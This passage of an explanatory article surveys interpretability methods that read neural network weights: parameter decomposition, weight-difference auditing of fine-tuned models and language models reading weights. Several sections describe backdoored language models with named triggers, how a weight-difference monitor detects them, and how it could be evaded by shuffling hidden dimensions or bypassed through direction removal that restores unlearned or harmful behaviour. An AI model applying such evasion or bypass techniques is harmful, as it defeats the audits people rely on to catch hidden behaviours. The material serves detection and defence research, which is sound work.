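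The method also drops the fixed $k$. A small auxiliary network for each component looks at how strongly the input activates it and predicts its *causal importance*, $g_c(x)$, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random mask,

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\, r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays intact. One with importance 0.95 may lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with importance 0 may lose any amount. With $W'$ for the masked weights, the loss is

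$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L = {} & \frac1N \sum_l \Big\lVert W^l - \sum_c u^l_c v_c^{l\top} \Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1\, D\big(f(x;W'),\, f(x;W)\big) \\
& + \frac{\beta_2}{L} \sum_l D\big(f(x;W'^{\,l}),\, f(x;W)\big) + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} g^l_c(x)^p .
\end{aligned}$$

The squared error makes the components sum to the $N$ original weights. The $\beta_1$ term requires the masked network to give the same output as the original. The $\beta_2$ term does the same while masking only one of the $L$ matrices at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The $\beta_3$ term pushes importance towards zero, so a component keeps a high importance only if removing it would change the output.

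Removing components by random amounts catches mistakes that removing all the unimportant ones at once would miss. Suppose one component adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the simpler test could make both seem unimportant. Removing only one changes the score by 3, and random masks eventually reveal this.

They also discourage *feature splitting*, in which a method replaces one general mechanism with many narrow copies. If only one copy counted as important on each input, the random masks would partly switch the other copies back on, and the output would be too large.

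### Five features in two dimensions

Both papers tested their methods on a larger version of the earlier three-feature network. It computes $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ and compresses five features into two dimensions. When only feature $c$ is present, only column $w_c$ of $W$ matters. The expected components of $W$ are therefore the five matrices $w_c e_c^\top$, each of which reads one feature and writes its direction.

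SVD can return at most two components, because $W$ has rank two. If the five columns have length one and form a regular pentagon, both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, and one valid pair of reading directions is

$$v_1 = (0.63,\ 0.20,\ -0.51,\ -0.51,\ 0.20), \qquad v_2 = (0,\ 0.60,\ 0.37,\ -0.37,\ -0.60).$$

Each direction mixes at least four features, and since the singular values are equal, rotating the pair would give another valid SVD.

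The learned components came much closer to the true columns. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true column and its best match, and the average ratio of their lengths. It also includes results for a network with forty features in ten dimensions.

| Method | Five features: cosine | Five features: length | Forty features: cosine | Forty features: length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
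| Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

In the five-feature network, the attribution-based components point in the right direction but are about 10% too short, probably because the simplicity loss penalises their singular values. The stochastic method penalises only how often a component is needed. It started with 20 components for the same network, and the 15 unneeded ones shrank to almost nothing.

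This is a fairly easy test, because anyone who knew that the inputs arrive one coordinate at a time could have read the columns directly from the matrix. A harder test uses a network with 50 neurons that learns 100 functions of the form $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, so each neuron has to help with several functions. The stochastic method split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 components, one per function, whereas an SVD could return at most 50. Each component used the same neurons as the original network does for that function.

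The researchers did not know in advance how the matrix out of the neurons should be decomposed. The attribution-based method had found 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found a single block of rank 50 that is active on every input, and the later paper attributes the earlier result to a bad choice of $k$. But when the researchers set the importance penalty too high, the stochastic method also split this matrix into about one component per function. The masked network then reproduced the outputs badly, which is a good reason to reject that setting. Still, the number of components depends partly on the chosen penalty.

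### Decomposing a whole language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published the first decomposition of a complete language model by these methods. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and they trained it on text from the Pile, a large public collection. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 available components, and an average token needed 205.

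Their main change was to add an adversary. Random masks seldom hit on the most damaging combination among thousands of components. The new method uses gradients to search for the masks that change the output most, while leaving the important components alone. Training then has to find components and importance values that withstand this. The full loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal L = \beta_1 \mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c^{\,p} + \beta_4 \sum_c g_c^{\,p} \log_2(1+n_c) + \beta_5 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 .$$

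The first two terms compare the original output with the output under adversarial and random masks. $\Delta$ is what remains of the weights after subtracting the components, so the components and $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original weights. The last term keeps $\Delta$ small.

The $\beta_4$ term is also new, and $n_c$ is the total importance of component $c$ over a batch of text. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed components that did one job when the input pointed along their reading direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way. Singular vectors in GPT-2 combine fire and ice in the same way. The new term lowers the penalty when such jobs are split between components. A component that is fully important at 200 positions has a penalty of $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$, while two components with 100 positions each have a combined penalty of about 1,332.

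The table shows how well the components predict text without $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
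| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important components alone therefore predict about as well as the model did after an eighth of its training. They reproduce much of its basic behaviour but lose most of what it learned later.

The adversary can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components that greatly change the output. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary could also add up many small interference effects that never combine in normal use. But they don't know how much robustness is enough. For now, whether a component counts as unimportant depends partly on how hard someone searched for a counterexample.

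### Attention behaviour that spans several heads

An SVD of each head's QK matrix gives every head its own components, so a behaviour shared by several heads appears as several unrelated parts. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed query and key matrices that cover all the heads in a layer. For head $h$, the QK matrix then becomes a sum over pairs of components:

$$W^h_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\, \big(u_{Q,c}^{h\top} u^h_{K,c'}\big)\, v_{K,c'}^\top .$$

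The number in brackets is the strength of one query–key pair in that head. In this model, the strength also depends on the distance between the two tokens. Once training has found the components, an analyst can calculate these strengths from the weights. But Bushnaq and colleagues needed the typical sign of each component's activation on text to decide whether a pair normally raises or lowers attention.

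The model's second attention layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components. One query-key pair is important on nearly every token and is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing this pair's query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and removing any other query component did not. Most researchers would label one head in this layer the previous-token head, but attention to recent tokens extends well beyond that head.

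Another pair connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly in one head and partly in a second. This helps the model recognise phrases like "it is unlikely", but the pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Why small circuits can mislead

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the components behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They learned a new set of importance values for this prediction alone, without the adversary, and six components were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. Four of these carry information about "princess" forward to "lost", and two respond to the verb. But when an adversary partly restored the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005.

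When the search included the adversary, 150 components remained. The worst masks still lowered the probability to 0.443, so this larger circuit is also incomplete. The six components can produce "her", but many of the others suppress competing predictions.

A second example suggests that adversarial masks can reflect the full model's behavior better than non-adversarial ones, and that a failure under them is not simply a sign of an unnaturally harsh test. The full model completes "< u , v" with ">" at a probability of 0.547. Deleting the circuit's components in the second layer's attention output from the full model lowers this to 0.015. In the circuit alone, the same deletion left the probability near 1 when the remaining components used their importance values as masks, but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the full model's result. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same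 problem wherever researchers learn masks without an adversary, which would include masks over singular directions.

### Comparison with transcoders and fine-tuning

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders, the closest alternative, by replacing all four MLP layers with each kind of decomposition. For the same number of active parts, their components increased the loss less than transcoders did, whichever way they counted the parts.

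The comparison favours their method, because they trained the components to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When they trained both on the same objective, the components no longer had a clear advantage. The components still held up better than the transcoders on objectives not used in training.

They also tested whether each component activates on a coherent kind of text. A language model was given several passages that activate a component and one that does not, and had to pick out the odd one. When importance values below 0.1 were discarded, the components scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer. The difference was clearer when they varied the number of available components from half to four times the original. The number in use barely changed, whereas larger transcoders kept producing more and narrower features.

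Bushnaq and colleagues also tested editing the model by hand. They found a component that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its writing direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less and other text more. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had components devoted to them, so other edits may be harder.

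They list three further limitations. Rank and frequency are only stand-ins for simplicity, which has no agreed measure. Their diagrams of how components influence one another rely on gradients and do not describe the nonlinear functions in between, so nobody could compute the model's output from the diagrams. The model they studied is also very small.

### Larger models, one matrix at a time

Cao and colleagues reached larger models by giving up some of these requirements. Their method learns a sparse set of features from the residual stream and pairs each feature with one rank-one component. The component is switched on exactly when its feature is active. For a matrix with input $x$ and output $y = Wx$, training minimises

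$$\Big\lVert\, y - \sum_{c\ \text{active}} (v_c^\top x)\, u_c \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert R - \hat R \rVert^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the residual stream and $\hat R$ its reconstruction from the active features. The error comes directly from the matrix under study, whereas in Goodfire's method the signal has to travel back from the model's final output.

The components no longer have to sum to $W$. Cao and colleagues tried adding that requirement and the requirement about removing components in any combination, but dropped both after mixed or negative results. Their method therefore resembles a transcoder more than the earlier decompositions do, and they show that a transcoder is a special case of it. If the training text never uses some part of $W$, the components can omit that part.

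The tests covered one matrix in each of three models. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge read four passages that activate a component and one that does not, and identified the odd one out 62% of the time. For components from Goodfire's method, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as guessing. The average overlap between the tokens that activated two different components was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for Goodfire's method. A score at chance level means that Goodfire's method failed on this matrix, so the comparison gives little indication of how good 62% is.

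The largest model they tested was Qwen-3-8B. They trained 36,864 components for the attention output matrix of layer 17, with an average of 32 active per token, and again report a clear advantage. The method therefore works on a single matrix of an eight-billion-parameter model, but nobody has yet decomposed a whole model of that size.

Cao and colleagues also use data to refine composition scores. They rank the connection from component $c_1$ to a later component $c_2$ by

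$$\mathbb E\big[g_{c_2}\, e_{c_1}\big]\; u_{c_1}^\top v_{c_2} ,$$

where $e_{c_1}$ is the amount that $c_1$ writes and $g_{c_2}$ is 1 when $c_2$ is active and 0 otherwise. The second factor comes from the weights and measures whether one component reads what the other writes. The first is large only if the two are active on the same text. In GPT-2, this connected components in heads 3.0 and 5.5, which respond to repeated names, to one in inhibition head 8.6. That agrees with earlier work on the John and Mary task, although training had used no labels from it.

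### Decomposing only what one kind of text uses

Another way to save computation is to decompose only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) train the decomposition on these target inputs and on general text at the same time. On the target inputs, a few rank-one components must reproduce the model's output while an adversary removes parts of everything else. On general text, a catch-all component containing the rest of each weight matrix stays switched on.

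They applied this to Goodfire's four-layer model, targeting CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model built from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with 2 or more on every other language tested.

In a 12-layer model, they targeted just two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 components. Removing the components specific to one line erased that line's completion and hardly affected other text.

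Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the writing directions of two pairs of components, and the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np". This is strong evidence that the components implement these associations, because training never rewarded components for being swappable, and they say these were the only two pairs they tried. They acknowledge, though, that short memorised phrases are an easy target.

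Repeating the numpy and pandas decomposition of the four-layer model from a different random start gave components that agreed closely with the first set, especially in what they read. Two runs of the full decomposition of that model agreed much less. Their best-matching components had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for one of their two directions and 0.51 for the other. SVD, by contrast, gives the same answer every time unless singular values are tied.

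Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism of rank two can be split into two components in many equally good ways. But until researchers know how much, they should be cautious about interpreting any single component from one run.

### Blind spots in the data

Components fitted to data can miss what is absent from the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this by running an ordinary decomposition on a five-feature toy network, using inputs with only one of the features. The components were correct for that feature but took arbitrary values for the other four. The same happened in the 12-layer model when they used only the two lines of Python. The components reproduced both completions, but removing them badly disrupted the model on other text.

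The general text and the catch-all component prevented this damage. They cannot help with a backdoor whose trigger appears in neither set of data, because the weights behind the backdoor would probably stay in the catch-all.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a partial answer for full decompositions. They describe components as a different set of coordinates for the same weights. The decomposed network therefore behaves exactly like the original on any input when every component and the remainder are switched on, whereas a transcoder may behave quite differently on unfamiliar text. But the importance values come from a network trained on the same data, and that network could assign low importance to a component on an input where a backdoor uses it.

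A decomposition must also account for weights that no training text needs. In the toy network decomposed on only one of its five features, many of the components that were never active contained weights for the other four. An auditor could apply static methods to such leftover weights in a language model, such as projecting them onto the vocabulary. The leftover weights would also contain noise, so finding many of them would be a reason to look closer, not evidence of a backdoor.

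These methods can also miss components because they favor explanations that use few of them, and more data would not fix this. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a number and randomly switched off one of its two attention layers during training, so that each layer learned to do the whole task. The decomposition missed many of the attention components because one working copy was enough to reproduce the output. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who used these methods to delete dangerous knowledge could remove every component the methods found and still leave a second working copy in the model.

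## Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor may only need to know what the latest stage of training added to a model. Developers usually start from a *base model*, which has learned from a huge amount of general text, and *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B available for download in July 2025, and the examples behind such models are often private. If the base model is public, though, anyone can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model:

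$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} .$$

### Why the difference is easier to read

The two-by-two matrix that introduced the SVD has singular values of 20 and 5. Suppose fine-tuning raises its top-right entry from 4 to 5. The new matrix has singular values of about 20.4 and 4.4, and its singular vectors have turned by about one degree. Someone who had only the new matrix would notice nothing unusual. The difference, however, is

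$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

a single component that reads the second input and writes to the first output.

Weight differences in real models often have a low rank too. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common, memory-saving way to fine-tune, guarantees this. It freezes the base weights and learns $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns, so the rank of $\Delta W$ can't exceed the number of columns in $B$.

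When fine-tuning changes all the weights, nothing guarantees a low rank, but Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect something close to it. Suppose training repeatedly presents a matrix with one input $v$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the step size, the total change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \Big( \sum_t g_t \Big) v^\top ,$$

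which has rank one however many steps there are. Ordinary fine-tuning uses many inputs, so its differences have higher rank. But if a secret trigger occurs in hundreds of examples, it probably produces similar inputs each time, and those updates would accumulate along a few directions.

### Directions from weights, alarms from activations

Zhong and Raghunathan turned this idea into a method for monitoring fine-tuned models. Without running the model, they first take the SVD of $\Delta W$ for each layer's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix. From each SVD they keep the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values as candidates for new behaviours, though the SVD does not show what those behaviours are.

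The second step runs the model and is the only step that uses data. After each layer, the monitor calculates the cosine between every token's residual stream vector and each of that layer's directions. It records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction on ordinary conversations, then flags any new input that produces a cosine outside one of these ranges.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If $n$ ordinary inputs come from the same distribution, the last one has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. In monitoring mode, the range widens after each alarm, so the method is designed to catch the *first* use of a trigger, and someone has to act on that alarm.

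The table shows results for models trained to obey harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. "After reply" includes alarms raised while the model was answering. The last column gives the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged from prompt | Flagged after reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
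| LoRA | Any one of those three | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Discussing OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.2% |
| All weights | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights | Two rare words together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All weights | Either of two rare words | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | A fixed phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

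The paper's text gives the range as 93–100%, which leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that row's result to the triggers "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the experiment with three rare triggers, detection after the reply rose only from 67% to 70%.

The models in the "all weights" rows are a fairly easy test, because half of their 1,252 fine-tuning examples contained the full trigger. A real attacker could hide a few poisoned examples among many thousands. An earlier version of the paper used models that were fine-tuned on poorer data and wrote incoherent text. On those models, the method caught only 56% of uses of the two-word trigger, and false alarms reached nearly 1.2%. Detection therefore depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

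The last row is stronger evidence. Zhong and Raghunathan compared these five models with the original Llama-2 base, so the differences also include the effects of ordinary training in how to answer and when to refuse. In one model, the twelfth strongest direction in an early attention layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. An analyst who looked only at the strongest direction would have missed it, and identifying it required prompts that contained the trigger.

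These models also show how much the subtraction matters. When the researchers took the SVD of the fine-tuned weights without the subtraction, the method still caught every triggered prompt in two models. In the other three it caught 6%, 7% and 41%, even though the researchers had loosened the threshold until about 10% of ordinary inputs raised an alarm.

### Unlearned topics and public models

The same method can detect questions about topics that developers have tried to remove from a model. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95.4% of harmful requests in a model trained to answer them with nonsense. For a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%.

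Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model ran, replacing $a$ with $a - (a \cdot u)\,u$. In the third model, unlearning had lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and removing the directions raised it to 56.2%, so much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights. This result required a threshold sensitive enough to flag 8.5% of ordinary inputs by mistake. In the Harry Potter model, the intervention restored the series' name, but the model attributed the books to R. L. Stine. Attackers can also use the technique. When combined with a short compliant opening to the reply, it raised the success rate of harmful requests to the nonsense-producing model to 82%, compared with at most 9.6% under other attacks.

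Nobody has a list of behaviours to look for in public models. Zhong and Raghunathan ran OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on a million conversations, collected the conversations with the most extreme cosines for each direction, and asked GPT-5.1 to summarise what those conversations had in common. Twenty-six of the summaries for Qwen mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen ranked first on both measures, but the summary counts did not reflect the gap between OLMo and Llama.

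All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Such prompts made up about 0.1% of OLMo's fine-tuning data. Politics made up 2–4% of that data but had no directions. The summaries also depend on the conversations, so this kind of audit would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in them.

Zhong and Raghunathan describe their approach as coarse. It assumes that SVD finds the right directions, handles superposition poorly, and doesn't explain how a model computes a new behaviour. A reader can also mislabel a direction by looking only at its most extreme conversation. For one Llama direction, that conversation was about Chinese politics, but most of the ten sampled conversations were about unrelated subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar.

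### Comparing training methods by their subspaces

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, used weight differences to ask whether training methods with different names do different things to a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA on mathematics solutions written by a stronger model. Six methods learned from the same pool of solutions:

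- *SFT* imitates every solution.
- *RFT* imitates only the correct ones.
- *RIFT* weights each solution by whether it is correct.
- *DFT* multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it.
- *Offline GRPO* weights a solution by how it compares with others for the same problem.
- *DPO* learns from pairs, raising the probability of a correct solution relative to a wrong one.

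For each of the 144 matrices that training changed, Nikolich and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the ten strongest written directions. The first *principal angle* is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two sets of singular vectors, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U_1^\top U_2$.

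| Compared with SFT | Cosine between whole updates | Smallest angle (median) | Largest angle (median) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RFT | 0.98 | 7° | 36° |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 19° | 76° |
| DFT | 0.57 | 27° | 85° |
| DPO | 0.06 | 55° | 90° |

Filtering or weighting the solutions by correctness therefore hardly changed the direction of the update. The DPO and SFT subspaces, at 55°, overlap more than chance would explain. In spaces this large, two random ten-dimensional subspaces would have a smallest angle of roughly 80°. Nikolich and colleagues nonetheless call DPO's subspace nearly orthogonal to SFT's.

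Similar subspaces do not guarantee similar behaviour. The updates $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ have identical singular subspaces, but if one adds a habit, the other suppresses it. The cosine between the whole updates distinguishes them, because it is −1. But even when two updates of equal size have a cosine of 0.98, their difference is about a fifth as large as either update, which may be enough to encode a rarely used behaviour.

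Different weights also don't guarantee different behaviour. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT from another random start, the cosine between the two updates was 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. LoRA starts $A$ with random numbers. At the lowest learning rate, the two runs' strongest read directions were almost unrelated, while their strongest written directions had a cosine of 0.99. A model with weights halfway between the two had almost the same loss, so the runs probably found versions of the same solution. The close match between SFT and RFT comes partly from their shared random start.

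Accuracy did not follow the angles closely either. SFT, Offline GRPO and DFT all scored 87–88% on school mathematics problems despite their different directions. DPO scored 93.5%, but the model had scored 94.0% before any of this training. DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the examples, and its update was 13 times smaller than SFT's. DPO may have left the model's ability intact while the other methods damaged it.

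### The same network in a different order

Subtraction only makes sense if corresponding weights are in the same place in both models. Usually they are, because fine-tuning starts from the base weights. But the order of an MLP layer's neurons is arbitrary, the same problem that affects tiled SVD. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders them, the weights change but the function does not:

$$(W_{\text{out}} P^\top)\, f(P\, W_{\text{in}}\, x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x) .$$

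A layer with only 16 neurons has about 21 trillion such orderings.

An SVD of one matrix still works well after a model's hidden dimensions are reordered, because the singular values and the residual-stream directions stay the same. Subtracting the base model's weights does not work well after reordering. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that someone could evade their monitor by shuffling a model's hidden dimensions before releasing it. The difference from the base would then be suspiciously large, which would reveal the shuffling but not the backdoor.

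The symmetry also makes it harder to train one network to read another's weights, because the first network has to learn that all these orderings are equivalent. Researchers either design the reading network so that order cannot affect it or train it on reordered copies, according to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024). Atkinson retrained the last part of an image classifier 60,000 times, each time to recognise one of 1,000 classes, and trained a transformer to identify the class from the weights. At first, the right class was among the transformer's top ten predictions 47% of the time. With up to 400 reordered copies of each classifier, this rose to 86%, and the top prediction was right 71% of the time.

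Atkinson then checked whether the reader relied on superficial statistics, such as the spread of the weights in each layer. Reordering neurons without moving their matching weights ruins a classifier but preserves these statistics. Scrambling one layer this way lowered the reader's accuracy but left it far above chance, and scrambling more layers lowered it further. The reader had apparently learned something about how the layers fit together but still relied partly on superficial statistics.

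### Language models as readers

A model that reads weights and answers questions in words might describe problems nobody had trained it to recognise. Kabra and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters. A learned linear map turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector like those the model uses for words, and an added label identifies the matrix. The model then receives a question in English, such as whether the network has dead neurons, and chooses a short answer.

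They trained it on about 4,400 tiny transformers, many with deliberate but harmless faults, such as amplified attention weights or neurons set to zero. None had a backdoor. The fault most like one was a token that pushed the network towards a particular class wherever it appeared. They then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors of four kinds. The scores below give the chance that it rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

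| Backdoor | Total size of weights | Best hand-made statistic | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trigger at first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to hide from the statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Same as first, but 50 times weaker in training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The hand-made statistic measures the strength of the attention value and output weights, and it fails when a backdoor leaves little trace in them. The language model never leads by much on the backdoors that suit the statistic, but it does better than the statistic on the rest. Each row includes only about a dozen backdoored networks, so small differences could be due to chance.

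Its success probably does rest on statistics, though on a wider range of them. The questions concern properties such as the size of the weights and how concentrated their singular values are. Kabra and colleagues say that it detects signs that accompany backdoors rather than the mechanism itself. They also withheld the networks' token embeddings, so it could not identify the trigger. Starting from a version that had learned to do the networks' matrix multiplications lowered the overall score from 0.81 to 0.73. They did not test whether a much smaller detector trained on the same faults would do as well.

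*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested a general-purpose model with no special training in reading weights. The paper responds to a claim by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra can read and edit weights directly, which they call *weight-space programming*. Ahmed tested only reading, and used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received all the weights of a small image classifier, about 125,000 numbers, as plain text rounded to three decimals. It had no calculator and could not run the network. The prompt described the architecture but not the classes, and asked what data the network had been trained on.

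| Training images | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Cats and dogs | 88% | CIFAKE (real and generated images) | 30% |
| Fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
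| Satellite photographs | 99.6% | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

CIFAR-10 is one of the best-known image collections, and its small colour images and ten classes match the shape of several of these networks, so a correct answer could come from memory. The reordered outputs help show whether Claude was remembering the dataset or reading the weights. Claude found from the signs of the weights that four outputs formed a group, and these were the vehicles in their new positions. It then named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. In the satellite network, it correctly linked a green feature to one output but called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

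Some of its inferences did come from the numbers. It inferred that one barely trained network had received about three updates, because a running average that starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each update falls to about $0.9^3 = 0.729$ after three. For the Japanese characters, it noticed that the weights for red, green and blue had stayed close enough together to suggest greyscale images, although the prompt described the input as colour. Both deductions also depend on knowing the default settings of PyTorch, a programming library.

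Most of these results come from single runs, and no reader could be expected to follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. The study therefore doesn't rule out that language models can trace a network's computation, especially with tools. Ahmed suggests giving the model a network and one input and asking for the exact output. This would test tracing more directly, and remembering a famous dataset wouldn't help.
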